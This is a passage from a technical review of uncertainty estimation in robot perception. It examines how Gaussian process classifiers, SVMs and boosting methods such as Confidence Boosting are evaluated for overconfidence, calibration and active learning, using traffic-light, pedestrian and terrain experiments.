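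### How much depends on one missed car

The KITTI test has 5,000 background windows, so it can produce at most 5,000 false alarms. If a missed car is weighted more than 5,000 times as heavily as a false alarm, a single miss therefore outweighs all possible false alarms combined. Almost half of the logarithmic horizontal axis in the group's cost plots lies above this ratio.

The table compares two imaginary detectors on this test set. The cautious one stops for 4,000 of the 5,000 clear windows and misses no cars. The bold one stops for 500 of them and misses one car out of 2,000. For simplicity, the table assumes that their decisions stay the same at every ratio.

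| Cost ratio | Cautious detector | Bold detector | Car that never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 600 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,500 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 4,000 | 10,000,500 | 5,000 |

If the random sample of test images had left out that one car, the bold detector would have had the lowest cost at every ratio, 500. Averaging over ten runs helps only a little. If a detector misses one car in ten runs, its mean cost at a ratio of 10 million is about a million, and the standard error is also about a million.

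The group had good reason to consider such extreme cases, because errors that are rare in a test are bound to occur over a robot's working life. If a collision really is a million times as bad as a needless stop, the cautious detector is the right choice. But 2,000 cars are too few to show which detectors are safe enough. A detector that misses none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At a ratio of a million, that rate would be as bad as 1,500 needless stops for every car the robot met.

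The probabilities themselves are just as hard to check. Suppose a detector assigns a probability below one in a million to all 5,000 background windows and to none of the cars. Finding no cars among those 5,000 windows rules out only car rates above about 0.0006, the stopping threshold for a ratio of about 1,700. To confirm a rate as low as one in a million, the group would have needed about three million such windows, none containing a car. Beyond a ratio of 1,700, the test can therefore expose an overconfident detector but can't show that extreme confidence is justified. Tests of whole vehicles have the same problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of statistical methods for autonomous vehicles, lists extensive mileage as a requirement of the standard ways of estimating failure rates.

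With so little data at the extremes, the result can depend on which curve turns scores into probabilities. At a score of −5, the cumulative Gaussian curve, the usual choice for GPCs, gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A logistic curve, the kind used in Platt scaling and LogitBoost, can match it closely in the middle of the scale and still give about 2 in 10,000 at −5, some 700 times as much. Even 750 training windows are too few to show which curve is right.

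The share of objects in the data also matters. The KITTI detectors trained on two cars for every five background windows. The group defended this kind of ratio by arguing that engineers often use maps or 3D data to reduce the number of windows a detector must examine. But if only one window in a thousand contained a car, the odds of a car would be about 400 times lower than in training. A predicted probability of 0.01 would then correspond to a true chance of about 0.000025, and a vehicle that used the uncorrected value would make many needless stops.

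The experiment also treats each window as a separate decision, although a false alarm in any window would stop the whole car. If a detector examines 100 clear windows in an image and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, the car will stop for about 63% of such images. However, missing an object in one video frame might not cause a collision if the detector finds it in the next. Both effects change the consequences of an error, so a ratio that suits a whole journey may be wrong for a single window.

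### Testing at plausible costs

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by limiting the range of cost ratios. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains how common scores average over a range of these ratios. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, is equivalent to an average decision cost that weights every stopping threshold between 0 and 1 equally. Log loss (cross-entropy) instead gives equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the cost ratio.

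The Oxford plots resemble log loss in this respect, since their horizontal axis gives equal space to each power of ten. Ratios above 1,000 take up four sevenths of that axis but only about a thousandth of the Brier score's range, because they correspond to thresholds below about 0.001. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that cover only the ratios a decision-maker considers plausible. For a test with 2,000 cars, a range from 10 to 1,000 would give much steadier results than one extending to 10 million, but it would leave the rarest errors unexamined.

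Another approach separates the effect of bad probabilities from that of a poor ability to tell objects from background. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Brier curve, which plots a classifier's loss when its user trusts the probabilities and sets the threshold from the ratio of the losses assigned to the two kinds of error. This is essentially the Oxford experiment on a different scale. A second curve shows the lowest loss any threshold could achieve at each ratio, and the gap between the curves is the loss due to poor calibration.

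On KITTI this second curve could never exceed 5,000, because an engineer could always set the threshold to zero and stop for everything. Any total cost above 5,000 therefore came from giving some cars probabilities that were too low, and did not show that the classifier was worse at ranking cars above background. If the LIBSVM routine caused the gap in the SVMs' probabilities, the affected scores kept their order, so the fault would have raised the first curve and left the second unchanged. A plot with both curves might have led the group to examine the calibration before publishing.

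Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014) had already independently compared GPCs with a better-calibrated classifier in *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained several classifiers on the same 5,120 features and tested them on 288 images of pedestrians. With Platt scaling, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost had a squared probability error of 0.331, against 0.595 for a GPC with a squared exponential kernel. With a fixed curve in place of Platt scaling, AdaBoost's error was 0.797, so the choice of calibration determined which of the two methods had the lower error.

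The two classifiers differed in their detections as well as their probabilities. The GPC missed 60 of the 589 pedestrians and the calibrated AdaBoost missed 62, but the GPC produced 1,030 false detections against AdaBoost's 93. At those settings, the GPC would have been the better choice only if missing a pedestrian were more than about 470 times as bad as a false alarm, and its advantage would have depended on detecting two more pedestrians.

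## Can introspection be measured with one number and trained for?

The Oxford group compared its classifiers mostly by inspecting histograms and curves. A single number would be easier to compare, and a training algorithm could optimise it. *Confidence Boosting* (Triebel, Grimmett and Posner, 2013) proposed such a number and changed a boosting algorithm to optimise it.

### The point-biserial score

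They started from the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable has only two values. Here that variable is whether an answer is wrong, and the other is the answer's normalised entropy:

r = (μ_wrong − μ_right) / σ × √(n_wrong n_right / n²)

The two means are the average uncertainties of wrong and right answers, σ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty over all n answers, and n_wrong and n_right count each kind. The square root shrinks as errors become rarer and reaches zero when there are none. Triebel and colleagues thought this unfair to a classifier that is always right and confident, so they dropped it:

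r\* = (μ_wrong − μ_right) / σ

Suppose a classifier gives ten answers. Eight are right, four with an entropy of 0.1 and four with 0.3. The other two are wrong, with entropies of 0.5 and 0.9. The mean entropy is 0.2 for the right answers and 0.7 for the wrong ones, and the standard deviation across all ten is 0.237, so r\* is 2.11 and r is 0.85.

Dividing all ten entropies by ten would leave both scores unchanged, but the wrong answers would then have a mean entropy of 0.07, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.99. The score is therefore higher when a classifier is less certain about its errors than about its correct answers, but it can't detect overconfidence, the fault Triebel and colleagues wanted to fix.

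The maximum simplified score also depends on the error rate. Since r can't exceed 1, r\* can't exceed 2 when half the answers are wrong, 2.5 when a fifth are, and about 10 when one in a hundred is. A score of 4 would therefore be impossible for a classifier that is wrong a fifth of the time, but mediocre for one that is wrong one time in a hundred.

### A ranking without errors

Triebel and colleagues calculated r\* for six classifiers that distinguished "stop" from "lorries prohibited" signs, with 200 training images and 200 test images of each sign.

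| Classifier | Accuracy | r\* |
|---|---|---|
| GPC, squared exponential | 1.000 | −0.720 |
| GPC, linear | 1.000 | −0.863 |
| SVM, RBF | 1.000 | −0.959 |
| SVM, linear | 1.000 | −1.270 |
| LogitBoost | 1.000 | −196,189.581 |
| Confidence Boosting | 0.997 | 9.113 |

Each GPC scored higher than the SVM with the same type of kernel, and Triebel and colleagues took this as support for their earlier findings. But five of the six classifiers made no errors, so they had no wrong answers to average. The negative scores suggest that the software set the missing mean to zero. The score then becomes −μ_right/σ, which does not measure anything about errors.

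This leftover quantity penalises consistent confidence. A perfect classifier with an entropy of 0.01 on half its answers and 0.02 on the rest would score −3. Another perfect classifier, with entropies of 0 and 0.6, would rank higher with a score of −1, even though it is needlessly uncertain half the time. LogitBoost's score shows this problem. With even one error among 400 answers, r\* would have to lie between about −20 and 20. A value near −196,000 probably means that LogitBoost gave almost exactly the same entropy to every image.

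Confidence Boosting had a recall of 0.995, so it missed one sign out of 200. Its score of 9.1 means that this wrong answer had an entropy about nine standard deviations above the average for right answers. The group wanted this behaviour, but the score comes from a single image. The table can't be used to rank the six classifiers by introspection.

### Choosing weak classifiers by their score

Confidence Boosting is a small change to AdaBoost, which works as follows:

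1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Fit a weak classifier, often a decision stump, which compares one feature with a threshold. Try every feature and keep the stump with the lowest weighted error, ε.
3. Give this stump a vote of α = ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each example it misclassified by (1 − ε)/ε.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds. The sign of the weighted sum of votes is the label.

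If a stump has a weighted error of 0.2, its vote is 1.39 and the weights of its misclassified examples quadruple. Those examples then carry half the total weight, so the next stump has to do well on them.

Triebel and colleagues changed only the choice in step 2. Their algorithm still fits a stump for every feature. It then uses the cumulative Gaussian curve to turn the distance between each example's feature value and the threshold into a probability, and calculates the entropy. It keeps the stump with the highest r or r\* instead of the most accurate one. It can therefore choose a stump whose errors all lie close to its threshold over one that makes fewer errors but makes them far from its threshold.

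AdaBoost only needs each stump to do better than chance, so the training error still falls. It falls more slowly, though, so the classifier needs more stumps. Triebel and colleagues considered scoring stumps on a mixture of accuracy and introspection but wanted to avoid an extra setting. They hoped that introspective stumps would combine into an introspective classifier, but offered no proof.

In their one test of this, they trained AdaBoost and Confidence Boosting on the two signs, then tested both classifiers on an unseen class, the "roadworks ahead" sign. Both were fairly uncertain, Confidence Boosting more so. However, they published no entropies for the familiar signs, so Confidence Boosting may have been more uncertain about everything. AdaBoost was also an easy baseline, since it tends not to share LogitBoost's severe overconfidence.

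### Two numbers in place of one

Two years later, Triebel was working at the Technical University of Munich and had given up the score. Mund, Triebel and Cremers (2015), in *Active Online Confidence Boosting for Efficient Object Classification*, called it too restrictive, because it suits only cases with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They replaced it with two averages. If h is the uncertainty of an answer and 1 − h its confidence, then

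overconfidence o = the mean of 1 − h over the wrong answers

underconfidence u = the mean of h over the right answers

In the example of ten answers, o is 0.3 and u is 0.2. If all the entropies were a tenth as large, o would rise to 0.93 and u would fall to 0.02, so the two numbers together reveal overconfidence that r\* does not detect. The formula for r\* is equivalent to (1 − o − u)/σ, which combines the two faults and then divides by the spread.

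Mund and colleagues stressed that overconfidence and underconfidence are independent. A classifier that is certain when wrong and uncertain when right has the maximum of both. They considered overconfidence worse in active learning, because a program that is certain of its errors never asks a human to label them and so can't correct them, while underconfidence only wastes the human's time.

Neither quantity measures calibration, despite the names. A two-class classifier that gives 0.9 to every answer and is right nine times in ten is calibrated, but with normalised entropy as h, its overconfidence is 0.53 and its underconfidence 0.47. A calibrated two-class classifier that makes errors cannot bring both to zero. To have no overconfidence, it would have to make all its errors at a probability of 0.5. Calibration requires half of its answers at 0.5 to be right, and those count as underconfident.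 With an error rate of 25%, its underconfidence would then be at least one third.

Overconfidence alone is easy to reduce, since a classifier that always outputs 0.5 has none. It is also undefined for a classifier that makes no errors, so it would not have helped with the comparison on road signs.

### Boosting against confident errors

Mund and colleagues thought they could get a less overconfident classifier either by choosing a type that already has this property, such as a GPC, or by modifying a faster type. They thought GPCs were too slow for a robot that learns while a person waits, so they modified an existing online boosting method, which learns from one example at a time.

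In this method, each training example passes through a fixed series of weak learners (here, small random forests that also learn online). The example starts with a weight of 1. Each weak learner trains on it and then predicts its class. The algorithm adds a measure of how well the prediction agrees with the true label to a running total g, and gives the example a weight of exp(−g) for the next learner. Examples that the earlier learners got wrong therefore count for more.

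The original method, gradient boosting, defines agreement as the probability of the true class minus 1/C, where C is the number of classes. Mund and colleagues used confidence instead:

agreement = 1 − h, if the prediction is right

agreement = −(1 − h / (C − 1)), if it is wrong

The table shows the effect of a single weak learner when there are ten classes.

| Prediction | Uncertainty h | Agreement | Next weight |
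|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.90 | 2.46 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.98 | 2.66 |

With ten classes, Mund and colleagues' method gives confident and doubtful errors almost the same weight, although they described it as focusing on confident errors. This happens because the method divides by C − 1, a step they added after finding that it improved results substantially. Confidence mainly affects the weight of right answers. The larger change is that the method penalizes all errors more heavily. In the original method, the agreement can't fall below −0.1 with ten classes, so one wrong prediction raises an example's weight by at most 11%. In the new method, one wrong prediction more than doubles the weight.

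The program also has to decide which answers to refer to the human. Mund and colleagues have it refer those whose confidence falls below a threshold. In each round, the program raises the threshold from zero until the share of earlier wrong answers below it equals the share of earlier right answers above it. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right and the two shares meet at 80%, the program refers 80 of the 100 errors to the human, along with 180 right answers. An overconfident classifier gets a higher threshold, which partly compensates for the overconfidence. In an experiment, every true label is available for this calculation, but a working robot would know the labels only of examples it had asked about, which are mostly the doubtful ones.

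They tested the method on four standard machine learning data sets and two from robotics, RGBD and Begbroke. RGBD has 58,372 images of 89 household objects in 17 classes, and they used only the depth channel. Begbroke is the set of laser scans from the Oxfordshire science park. The table gives averages over 100 runs with active learning.

| Data set | Overconfidence: gradient boosting | Overconfidence: Confidence Boosting | Error rate: gradient boosting | Error rate: Confidence Boosting |
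|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGBD | 0.106 | 0.096 | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| Begbroke | 0.239 | 0.163 | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| USPS | 0.165 | 0.152 | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Letter | 0.140 | 0.134 | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| Pendigits | 0.219 | 0.168 | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| DNA | 0.126 | 0.087 | 8.7% | 7.2% |

Confidence Boosting had lower overconfidence and fewer errors on all six data sets, whether or not the training examples were chosen at random. On five of the six, the error rate fell by a much larger proportion than overconfidence did. On Letter, the error rate fell by 55% and overconfidence by 4%. The harsher treatment of errors may explain much of this gain. Mund and colleagues could have tested this with a version that gave every wrong prediction an agreement of −1, whatever its confidence, but they did not report one.

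Mund and colleagues also did not tabulate underconfidence. Their histograms for DNA show that Confidence Boosting lowered confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, though more in the wrong ones, so some of the fall in overconfidence came with more doubt about right answers. Better evidence comes from a curve that plots, for each confidence threshold, the share of wrong answers below it against the share of right answers above it. Lowering every confidence in the same proportion would not change this curve, and Confidence Boosting still did better on it than gradient boosting. They published the curve for only one data set.

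A GPC was slightly less overconfident than Confidence Boosting and had a lower error rate on DNA, 5.5% against 7.2%, but it took far longer to run and could not be trained efficiently on most of the other data sets. In *Stream-based Active Learning for efficient and adaptive classification of 3D objects* (2016), Narr, Triebel and Cremers returned to choosing a suitable type of classifier. They extended Mondrian forests, an online method whose result does not depend on the order of the data, and found them less overconfident than standard random forests. In the corrigendum to the journal paper, Grimmett and colleagues still described training for introspection as something they were exploring.

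### Is an uncertainty of 0.9 one mistake in ten?

Under the journal paper's stricter standard, a classifier should make one mistake in ten when its uncertainty is 0.9. This conflicts with calibration if uncertainty means normalised entropy, because a calibrated two-class classifier gets about 32% of such answers wrong. If the standard also sets the error rate at other values to one minus the uncertainty, errors would become less common as uncertainty rose, and an answer with no uncertainty would always be wrong.

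Replacing "uncertainty" with "confidence" fixes the rule only if confidence means the probability of the favoured class. Mund and colleagues define it as 1 − h, where h is the entropy, so a confidence of 0.9 means an entropy of 0.1. A calibrated two-class classifier gets 1.3% of such answers wrong, so one that got 10% wrong would be badly overconfident.

The same confusion reappeared in deep learning. In *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) defined uncertainty as perfectly calibrated when the error rate equals the normalised entropy. Their uncertainty calibration error sorts answers into bins by entropy and averages the gap between each bin's error rate and its mean entropy. They conceded that entropy does not generally equal the error rate, but argued that lower uncertainty should at least go with fewer errors. That is a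 reason to expect entropy and error rate to rise together, but not to expect them to be equal.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) applies the same measure to signals from optical pulse sensors. For two classes, it changes the ideal error rate to half the entropy, because an answer with an entropy of 1 should be right half the time. This makes the ideal error rate correct at an entropy of 1, but not at intermediate values.

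| Normalised entropy | Error rate if calibrated (two classes) | Error rate = entropy | Error rate = half of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.47 | 10% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

With more than two classes, the entropy also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability. Suppose it gives its top class 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 evenly. The entropy is 0.47 with two classes, 0.24 with ten and 0.17 with a hundred, slowly approaching the error rate of 0.1. This may be why the definition looked reasonable to Laves and colleagues, who tested it on image sets with up to a hundred classes. But if the classifier gives the whole remaining 0.1 to just one of the other ninety-nine classes, the entropy is only 0.07. No single curve therefore converts entropy into an error rate when there are more than two classes. An engineer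 who wants to check calibration should compare probabilities with frequencies directly, but can still use entropy to sort answers from most to least doubtful.

### A second Confidence Boosting

*Confidence ensembles* (Zoppi and Popov, 2025) introduced another algorithm called Confidence Boosting, or ConfBoost, for tabular data. The paper does not build on the earlier work, and none of its 97 references is to Triebel, Grimmett or Mund. It presents the use of confidence during training as ConfBoost's most important innovation, although the algorithms of 2013 and 2015 had both already done this.

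ConfBoost trains a copy of any existing classifier on a random sample of the data and measures that copy's confidence on every training example. With the study's settings, it doubles the weight of each example whose confidence is below a threshold and halves the weight of the rest. It then draws the next copy's sample according to these weights, and at the end it averages the predictions of all the copies. The weights don't depend on whether the copy was right, so ConfBoost can also learn from unlabelled data. But an example that the copy gets confidently wrong loses half its weight, whereas in Mund and colleagues' method such an example gains the most.

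Zoppi and Popov name only one predecessor for training on confidence, a report that Popov co-wrote. In *Evaluation of Confidence-based Ensembling in Deep Learning Image Classification*, Rosales, Popov and Paulitsch (2023) trained a second neural network only on images that the first classified with low confidence. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, none of their pairs of networks beat the first network alone, and a set of three gained 0.10%. The more narrowly they restricted the second network to low-confidence images, the more confident errors it made. Their measure of uncertainty, the smaller of the highest class probability and 1 minus that probability, may have contributed to these results. It works for two classes, but with 1,000 classes a network that spreads its probability evenly has a highest probability of 0.001, and so counts as almost certain.

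Zoppi and Popov had better results with tabular data. They used 23 data sets on network attacks, disk failures and faults in industrial equipment, and measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. ConfBoost with decision trees averaged 0.805, against 0.747 for a single tree and 0.796 for a random forest. The lead over the forest is small, and the comparison favored ConfBoost because its figure averages the best result on each data set from 54 combinations of settings, while the forest ran with its default settings.

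They also removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data and measured how many of these the classifiers still labelled as anomalies. A decision tree caught 43%, and ConfBoost with decision trees caught 67%. This resembles the Oxford unseen-class test, but here an unseen attack has a correct label, "anomaly", and a classifier succeeds by choosing it, whatever its confidence. The experiment therefore did not test whether training on confidence makes a classifier's uncertainty estimates more accurate. The 67% is also hard to interpret without the matching false alarm rate, because a detector that labelled everything an anomaly would catch 100%.

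## Did introspective classifiers help robots ask better questions and judge terrain?

The Oxford group tried Gaussian process classifiers for robots that learn from a person's answers before Mund and colleagues adapted boosting for the same purpose. Active learning usually uses uncertainty sampling, in which the robot asks a person to label the examples its classifier is least sure of. A robot with an overconfident classifier seldom asks about its errors, so the group expected a more introspective classifier to lead to better questions.

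Roboticists had already used related ways of choosing data. Dima and colleagues (2004) estimated how likely each outdoor image patch was and asked people to label only the most surprising ones. Paul and Newman (2011) had a robot find the images that its model of a place explained worst, then retrieve related images to improve the model. In 2012 Paul and colleagues suggested using a GPC's uncertainty about laser scans to choose what a person should label next, and a year later Triebel and colleagues tested this idea on traffic lights.

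### Labelling the traffic lights of Paris

Self-driving cars of the time relied on maps that marked permanent features such as traffic lights. People made these maps by hand for each route, which was expensive. Triebel and colleagues wanted a detector to do most of the work and ask a person about the difficult cases. The mapping takes place after the drive, so the program can wait for an answer, which a moving car often can't do. Their program works in rounds:

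1. Train an IVM, the sparse version of the GPC, on the windows labelled so far.
2. Classify the next batch of 1,000 windows.
3. Calculate the normalised entropy of each answer, and keep the windows above 0.97.
4. Ask a person to label the most uncertain of these, up to a maximum of 50.
5. Add the newly labelled windows to the training set and start again.

With two classes, an entropy above 0.97 means a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. Because of the IVM's averaging, the range of latent means that meet this threshold widens with the latent variance, from within about 0.27 of zero at a variance of 0.1 to within 0.76 at a variance of 8. The IVM therefore selects for labelling some unfamiliar windows that it would have classified confidently from the mean alone. An SVM selects only windows whose scores are near the midpoint of its Platt curve, however unfamiliar the others are.

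### Better questions or more of them?

Triebel and colleagues ran a crossover experiment to test whether a classifier chooses examples that help only classifiers of its own type. They trained an IVM and an SVM on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background windows, then showed both another 1,000 windows. Each classifier chose up to 50 of these, all with an entropy above 0.97, which gave two enlarged training sets. The group trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each set and tested all four on a further 1,000 windows.

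Across 100 repetitions, both types of classifier did better when trained on the IVM's choices. The difference was significant at the 95% level but small in absolute terms, since the published plot of precision and recall covers only 95% to 100%.

The fixed threshold makes this result harder to interpret. An SVM's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 only if A f + B, the quantity inside its Platt curve, is within about 0.41 of zero. This range covers scores within 0.2 of the curve's midpoint if A is −2, but only those within 0.08 if A is −5. A robot with an overconfident SVM may therefore ask fewer questions, and its training set may be worse just because it is smaller.

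Triebel and colleagues did not report how many questions either classifier asked in the crossover. Their longer experiment suggests that the number could well have differed between the two. The IVM's training set in that experiment started at 550 windows, and the plot of its growth over ten rounds of questions ends at 650. The IVM thus asked about ten questions per round at most, far below the limit of 50, so the threshold usually determined the number. A more confident SVM would probably have asked even fewer.

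An earlier workshop version of the work, *Introspective Active Learning for Scalable Semantic Mapping*, largely answers this objection. In it, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues had each classifier choose 10 windows in the crossover. Both types again did better with the IVM's choices, this time at a significance level above 99.9%. Since both chose the same number of windows, the advantage must come from which ones the IVM chose.

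The steepness of the SVM's curve can't explain the workshop result either, because a steeper curve doesn't change how the windows rank by uncertainty, so the robot would still ask about the same ten. A badly placed midpoint could explain it, because the wrong windows would then be treated as borderline. An engineer could correct that calibration fault while keeping the single boundary. The experiments don't separate the effect of a misplaced midpoint from the effect of averaging over models.

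### Eleven rounds of learning

In the longer experiment, each classifier selected its own examples for labelling over eleven rounds. Both started with 50 traffic lights and 500 background windows, and each new batch had the same 1:10 ratio. The IVM began with a lower F1 score than the SVM but had overtaken it by the third round. It stayed ahead from then on, and the 95% confidence intervals for their averages over 100 runs did not overlap. The IVM improved faster early on partly because it had more room to improve, but this does not explain its higher final score.

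Both classifiers also improved faster when they selected the windows to be labelled by uncertainty than when the windows were chosen at random, so even the SVM's uncertainty was useful. One likely reason is that uncertainty sampling found more traffic lights, the rarer class. In the first round, the windows that the IVM was least certain about all involved traffic lights, while those it was most certain about were background, mostly plain surfaces such as tarmac. Ten windows chosen at random from a batch would include only about one light. By the fourth round, the IVM was very certain about the lights it had initially been uncertain about.

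The questions and the test windows came from the same part of the Paris video, where neighbouring frames look alike. After a person had labelled a light in one round, almost the same view of it could appear in the next round's test. Testing this way is reasonable for a program that maps one route, since it has to identify those particular lights correctly, but it makes the learning curves weaker evidence of how the detector would do on new streets.

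Training time also matters when a robot retrains its classifier after every batch. At the speeds Triebel and colleagues reported, eleven rounds would take about 17 seconds with an IVM and nearly two hours with an SVM. But the SVM's time includes a search for good settings in every round, which takes 1,440 fits of roughly 0.4 seconds each. An SVM that kept its settings from the first round could probably have retrained as quickly as the IVM.

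### Forgetting old data

A robot that keeps asking questions and storing the answers will eventually run out of memory. Triebel and colleagues therefore tested a version of the IVM that kept at most 550 training windows, the number it started with. The IVM already calculates how much each window reduces the entropy of its approximation. After each round, the program deleted the windows with the smallest reductions until 550 remained. This version's F1 scores matched those of the IVM that kept every window.

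This was an easy test because the program could delete the surplus 100 windows without losing any that the classifier was using. The unlimited training set grew to 650 windows at most, and the IVM used only a fifth of them, about 130, to make predictions. A robot that worked for years would have to discard far more data than it kept.

Triebel and colleagues also noted that their method scores each window separately. Two windows may each seem to add little, even though deleting both would lose a good deal, as might happen with two similar views of one unusual light. They saw no harm from this in their results, but said the method needed more extensive experiments before wider use in robotics.

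### Pedestrians in whole photographs

Besides asking for a label when a detection is doubtful, a robot can run a slower, more accurate classifier on that part of the image or move a sensor closer. Blair and colleagues had such uses in mind when they extended the 2013 Oxford comparison to pedestrians. Their detectors searched whole photographs at several scales, whereas the Oxford group's classifiers were given windows cut out in advance.

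The table gives their results for 589 pedestrians in 288 photographs. The "fixed curve" is the one LogitBoost uses. The squared error is twice the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, so a detector that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.5.

| Detector | Missed | False detections | F1 | Squared error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
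| AdaBoost, fixed curve | 46 | 326 | 0.745 | 0.797 | 0.058 |
| AdaBoost, Platt scaling | 62 | 93 | 0.872 | 0.331 | 0.058 |
| AdaBoost, isotonic regression | 68 | 64 | 0.888 | 0.346 | 0.061 |
| AdaBoost, then GPC | 84 | 118 | 0.833 | 0.410 | varies |
| LogitBoost | 48 | 341 | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.060 |
| SVM, linear, fixed curve | 104 | 548 | 0.598 | 0.691 | 0.45 |
| GPC, squared exponential | 60 | 1,030 | 0.492 | 0.595 | 142 |
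| GPC, linear | 89 | 4,792 | 0.169 | 0.978 | 120 |
| Relevance vector machine | 84 | 1,811 | 0.348 | 1.207 | 8.68 |

Only three of the nine detectors had a lower squared error than always answering 0.5, and neither GPC used alone was one of them. The squared exponential GPC scored badly because it made so many false detections, though it didn't assign them very high probabilities. If the score averages over each detector's reports and misses, as the other values in the table suggest, the root-mean-square probability of those false detections was at most about 0.68. AdaBoost's false detections with the fixed curve mostly had probabilities close to 1. These figures agree with the Oxford finding that a GPC tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

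The results disagree on accuracy. In the 2013 traffic-light test, Grimmett and colleagues found the GPCs about as accurate as their rivals, so the extra caution seemed to sacrifice little accuracy. But on whole photographs, an operator checking every report would have had about 5.4 per photograph with the squared exponential GPC, compared with 2.2 with AdaBoost and Platt scaling.

False alarms matter much more when a detector searches whole images. If it examines 10,000 windows in each photograph, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand gives ten false alarms per photograph. In a test on 16,000 background windows cut out in advance, the same rate would give only 16 in total.

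The GPC's prior may also have contributed. A squared exponential GPC gives a probability near 0.5 to anything very unfamiliar, so with a detection threshold of 0.5, small errors can make the detector report unfamiliar background as pedestrians. A higher threshold would probably have helped. The squared exponential GPC had the largest area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector separates pedestrians from background across all thresholds, at 0.865 compared with 0.834 for AdaBoost with Platt scaling.

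Blair and colleagues also used the GPC to re-examine only the windows that AdaBoost had flagged. Compared with AdaBoost and its fixed curve, this removed 208 false detections but lost 38 real pedestrians. Platt scaling, which adds two fitted numbers, removed 233 and lost 16. The researchers hoped that the relevance vector machine, a sparse relative of the GPC, would need less computation. It was sixteen times as fast as the squared exponential GPC but had the worst squared error of all the methods.

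The GPC took about 2,400 times as long per image as AdaBoost. This ratio is only a rough guide because some of the programs were in C++ and others in MATLAB, but even a fourfold speedup on a graphics processor left the GPC far from real time. Blair and colleagues concluded in their paper that GPCs and AdaBoost with Platt scaling both gave more reliable confidence than the fixed curve, but added in the accompanying slides that GPCs were arguably not worth the extra computation, even as a second stage after AdaBoost. They did not test unseen classes, where GPCs had shown their clearest advantage over SVMs and LogitBoost in the Oxford experiments.

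### Ground a robot can cross

Terrain assessment seems better suited to a GPC. In *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier*, Berczi, Posner and Barfoot (2015) had an operator drive a robot for a short time while it gathered examples of ground it could and couldn't cross. The robot then predicted whether it could cross new ground. A short drive yields fairly few examples, which limits the computation a GPC needs, and the robot may soon meet ground unlike anything on that drive.

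Berczi and colleagues chose the GPC explicitly for its introspection. On real data, their system beat existing methods in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. However, it also used a richer description of the terrain, so the improvement can't be credited to the classifier alone. Coauthor Posner was a member of the Oxford group, so this work extends the group's research more than it independently checks it.

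Berczi and Barfoot soon moved to an easier problem. In *It's Like Déjà Vu All over Again* (2016), they argued that many robots only repeat paths that a person has already driven, so they don't need to assess terrain in general. Their new system compared the ground ahead with records of the same place from earlier supervised drives, and labelled any significant difference unsafe. It could not judge ground off the path. On two data sets from the University of Toronto, the system did better than methods that ignored location, including learned ones, and it allowed nearly full autonomy with only a stereo camera.

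In this system, the robot stops when what it senses differs from its past experience, so it does not need a classifier to give unfamiliar terrain a probability near one half. It compares each place only with that place's history, so one set of features no longer has to distinguish safe from unsafe ground everywhere.

The next version, *Looking High and Low* (2017), also took into account how much the terrain normally varied in each place. It modelled the heights in each small cell of ground as a mixture of Gaussians, because a cell in dense vegetation may contain both the ground and an overhanging branch. A 10 cm obstacle is ten standard deviations above normal on a flat path where measured heights usually vary by 1 cm, but only one in long grass where they vary by 10 cm. The system could therefore detect small obstacles on smooth ground without stopping for every clump of grass. In almost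 10 km of autonomous driving, it recognised a wider range of obstacles than two methods based on absolute differences in the terrain's geometry.

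## Which of the ideas survived in deep failure prediction?

Two of the Oxford group's ideas carried over to deep networks: averaging over many models, and uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data. Other roboticists stopped relying on a classifier's own probabilities and trained a second model to predict when the classifier would fail.

### Averaging over sampled networks

Like a Gaussian process classifier (GPC), a Bayesian neural network averages predictions over a probability distribution, but the distribution is over the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A GPC has to approximate its distribution over functions, but it can then average over the latent value with an exact formula. A deep network has millions of weights and no such formula, so engineers usually draw a limited number of sets of weights and average their predictions.

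Triebel was among the roboticists who tried this. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Feng, Durner, Triebel and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of drawing the weights. The first was Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during prediction, so each pass through the network uses a different subset of units. Feng and colleagues used a version that learns from the data how many units to switch off. The second was Laplace's method, which Williams and Barber had used for GPCs and which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights. Both methods replaced the average over all plausible models with an average over 50 samples.

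The network was ResNet50, an image network trained on a large public collection of photographs, with three layers added at the end. Dropout acted only on these layers and on the features entering them. All 50 samples therefore started from the same image features, so their average could not reflect uncertainty about how the network extracts those features.

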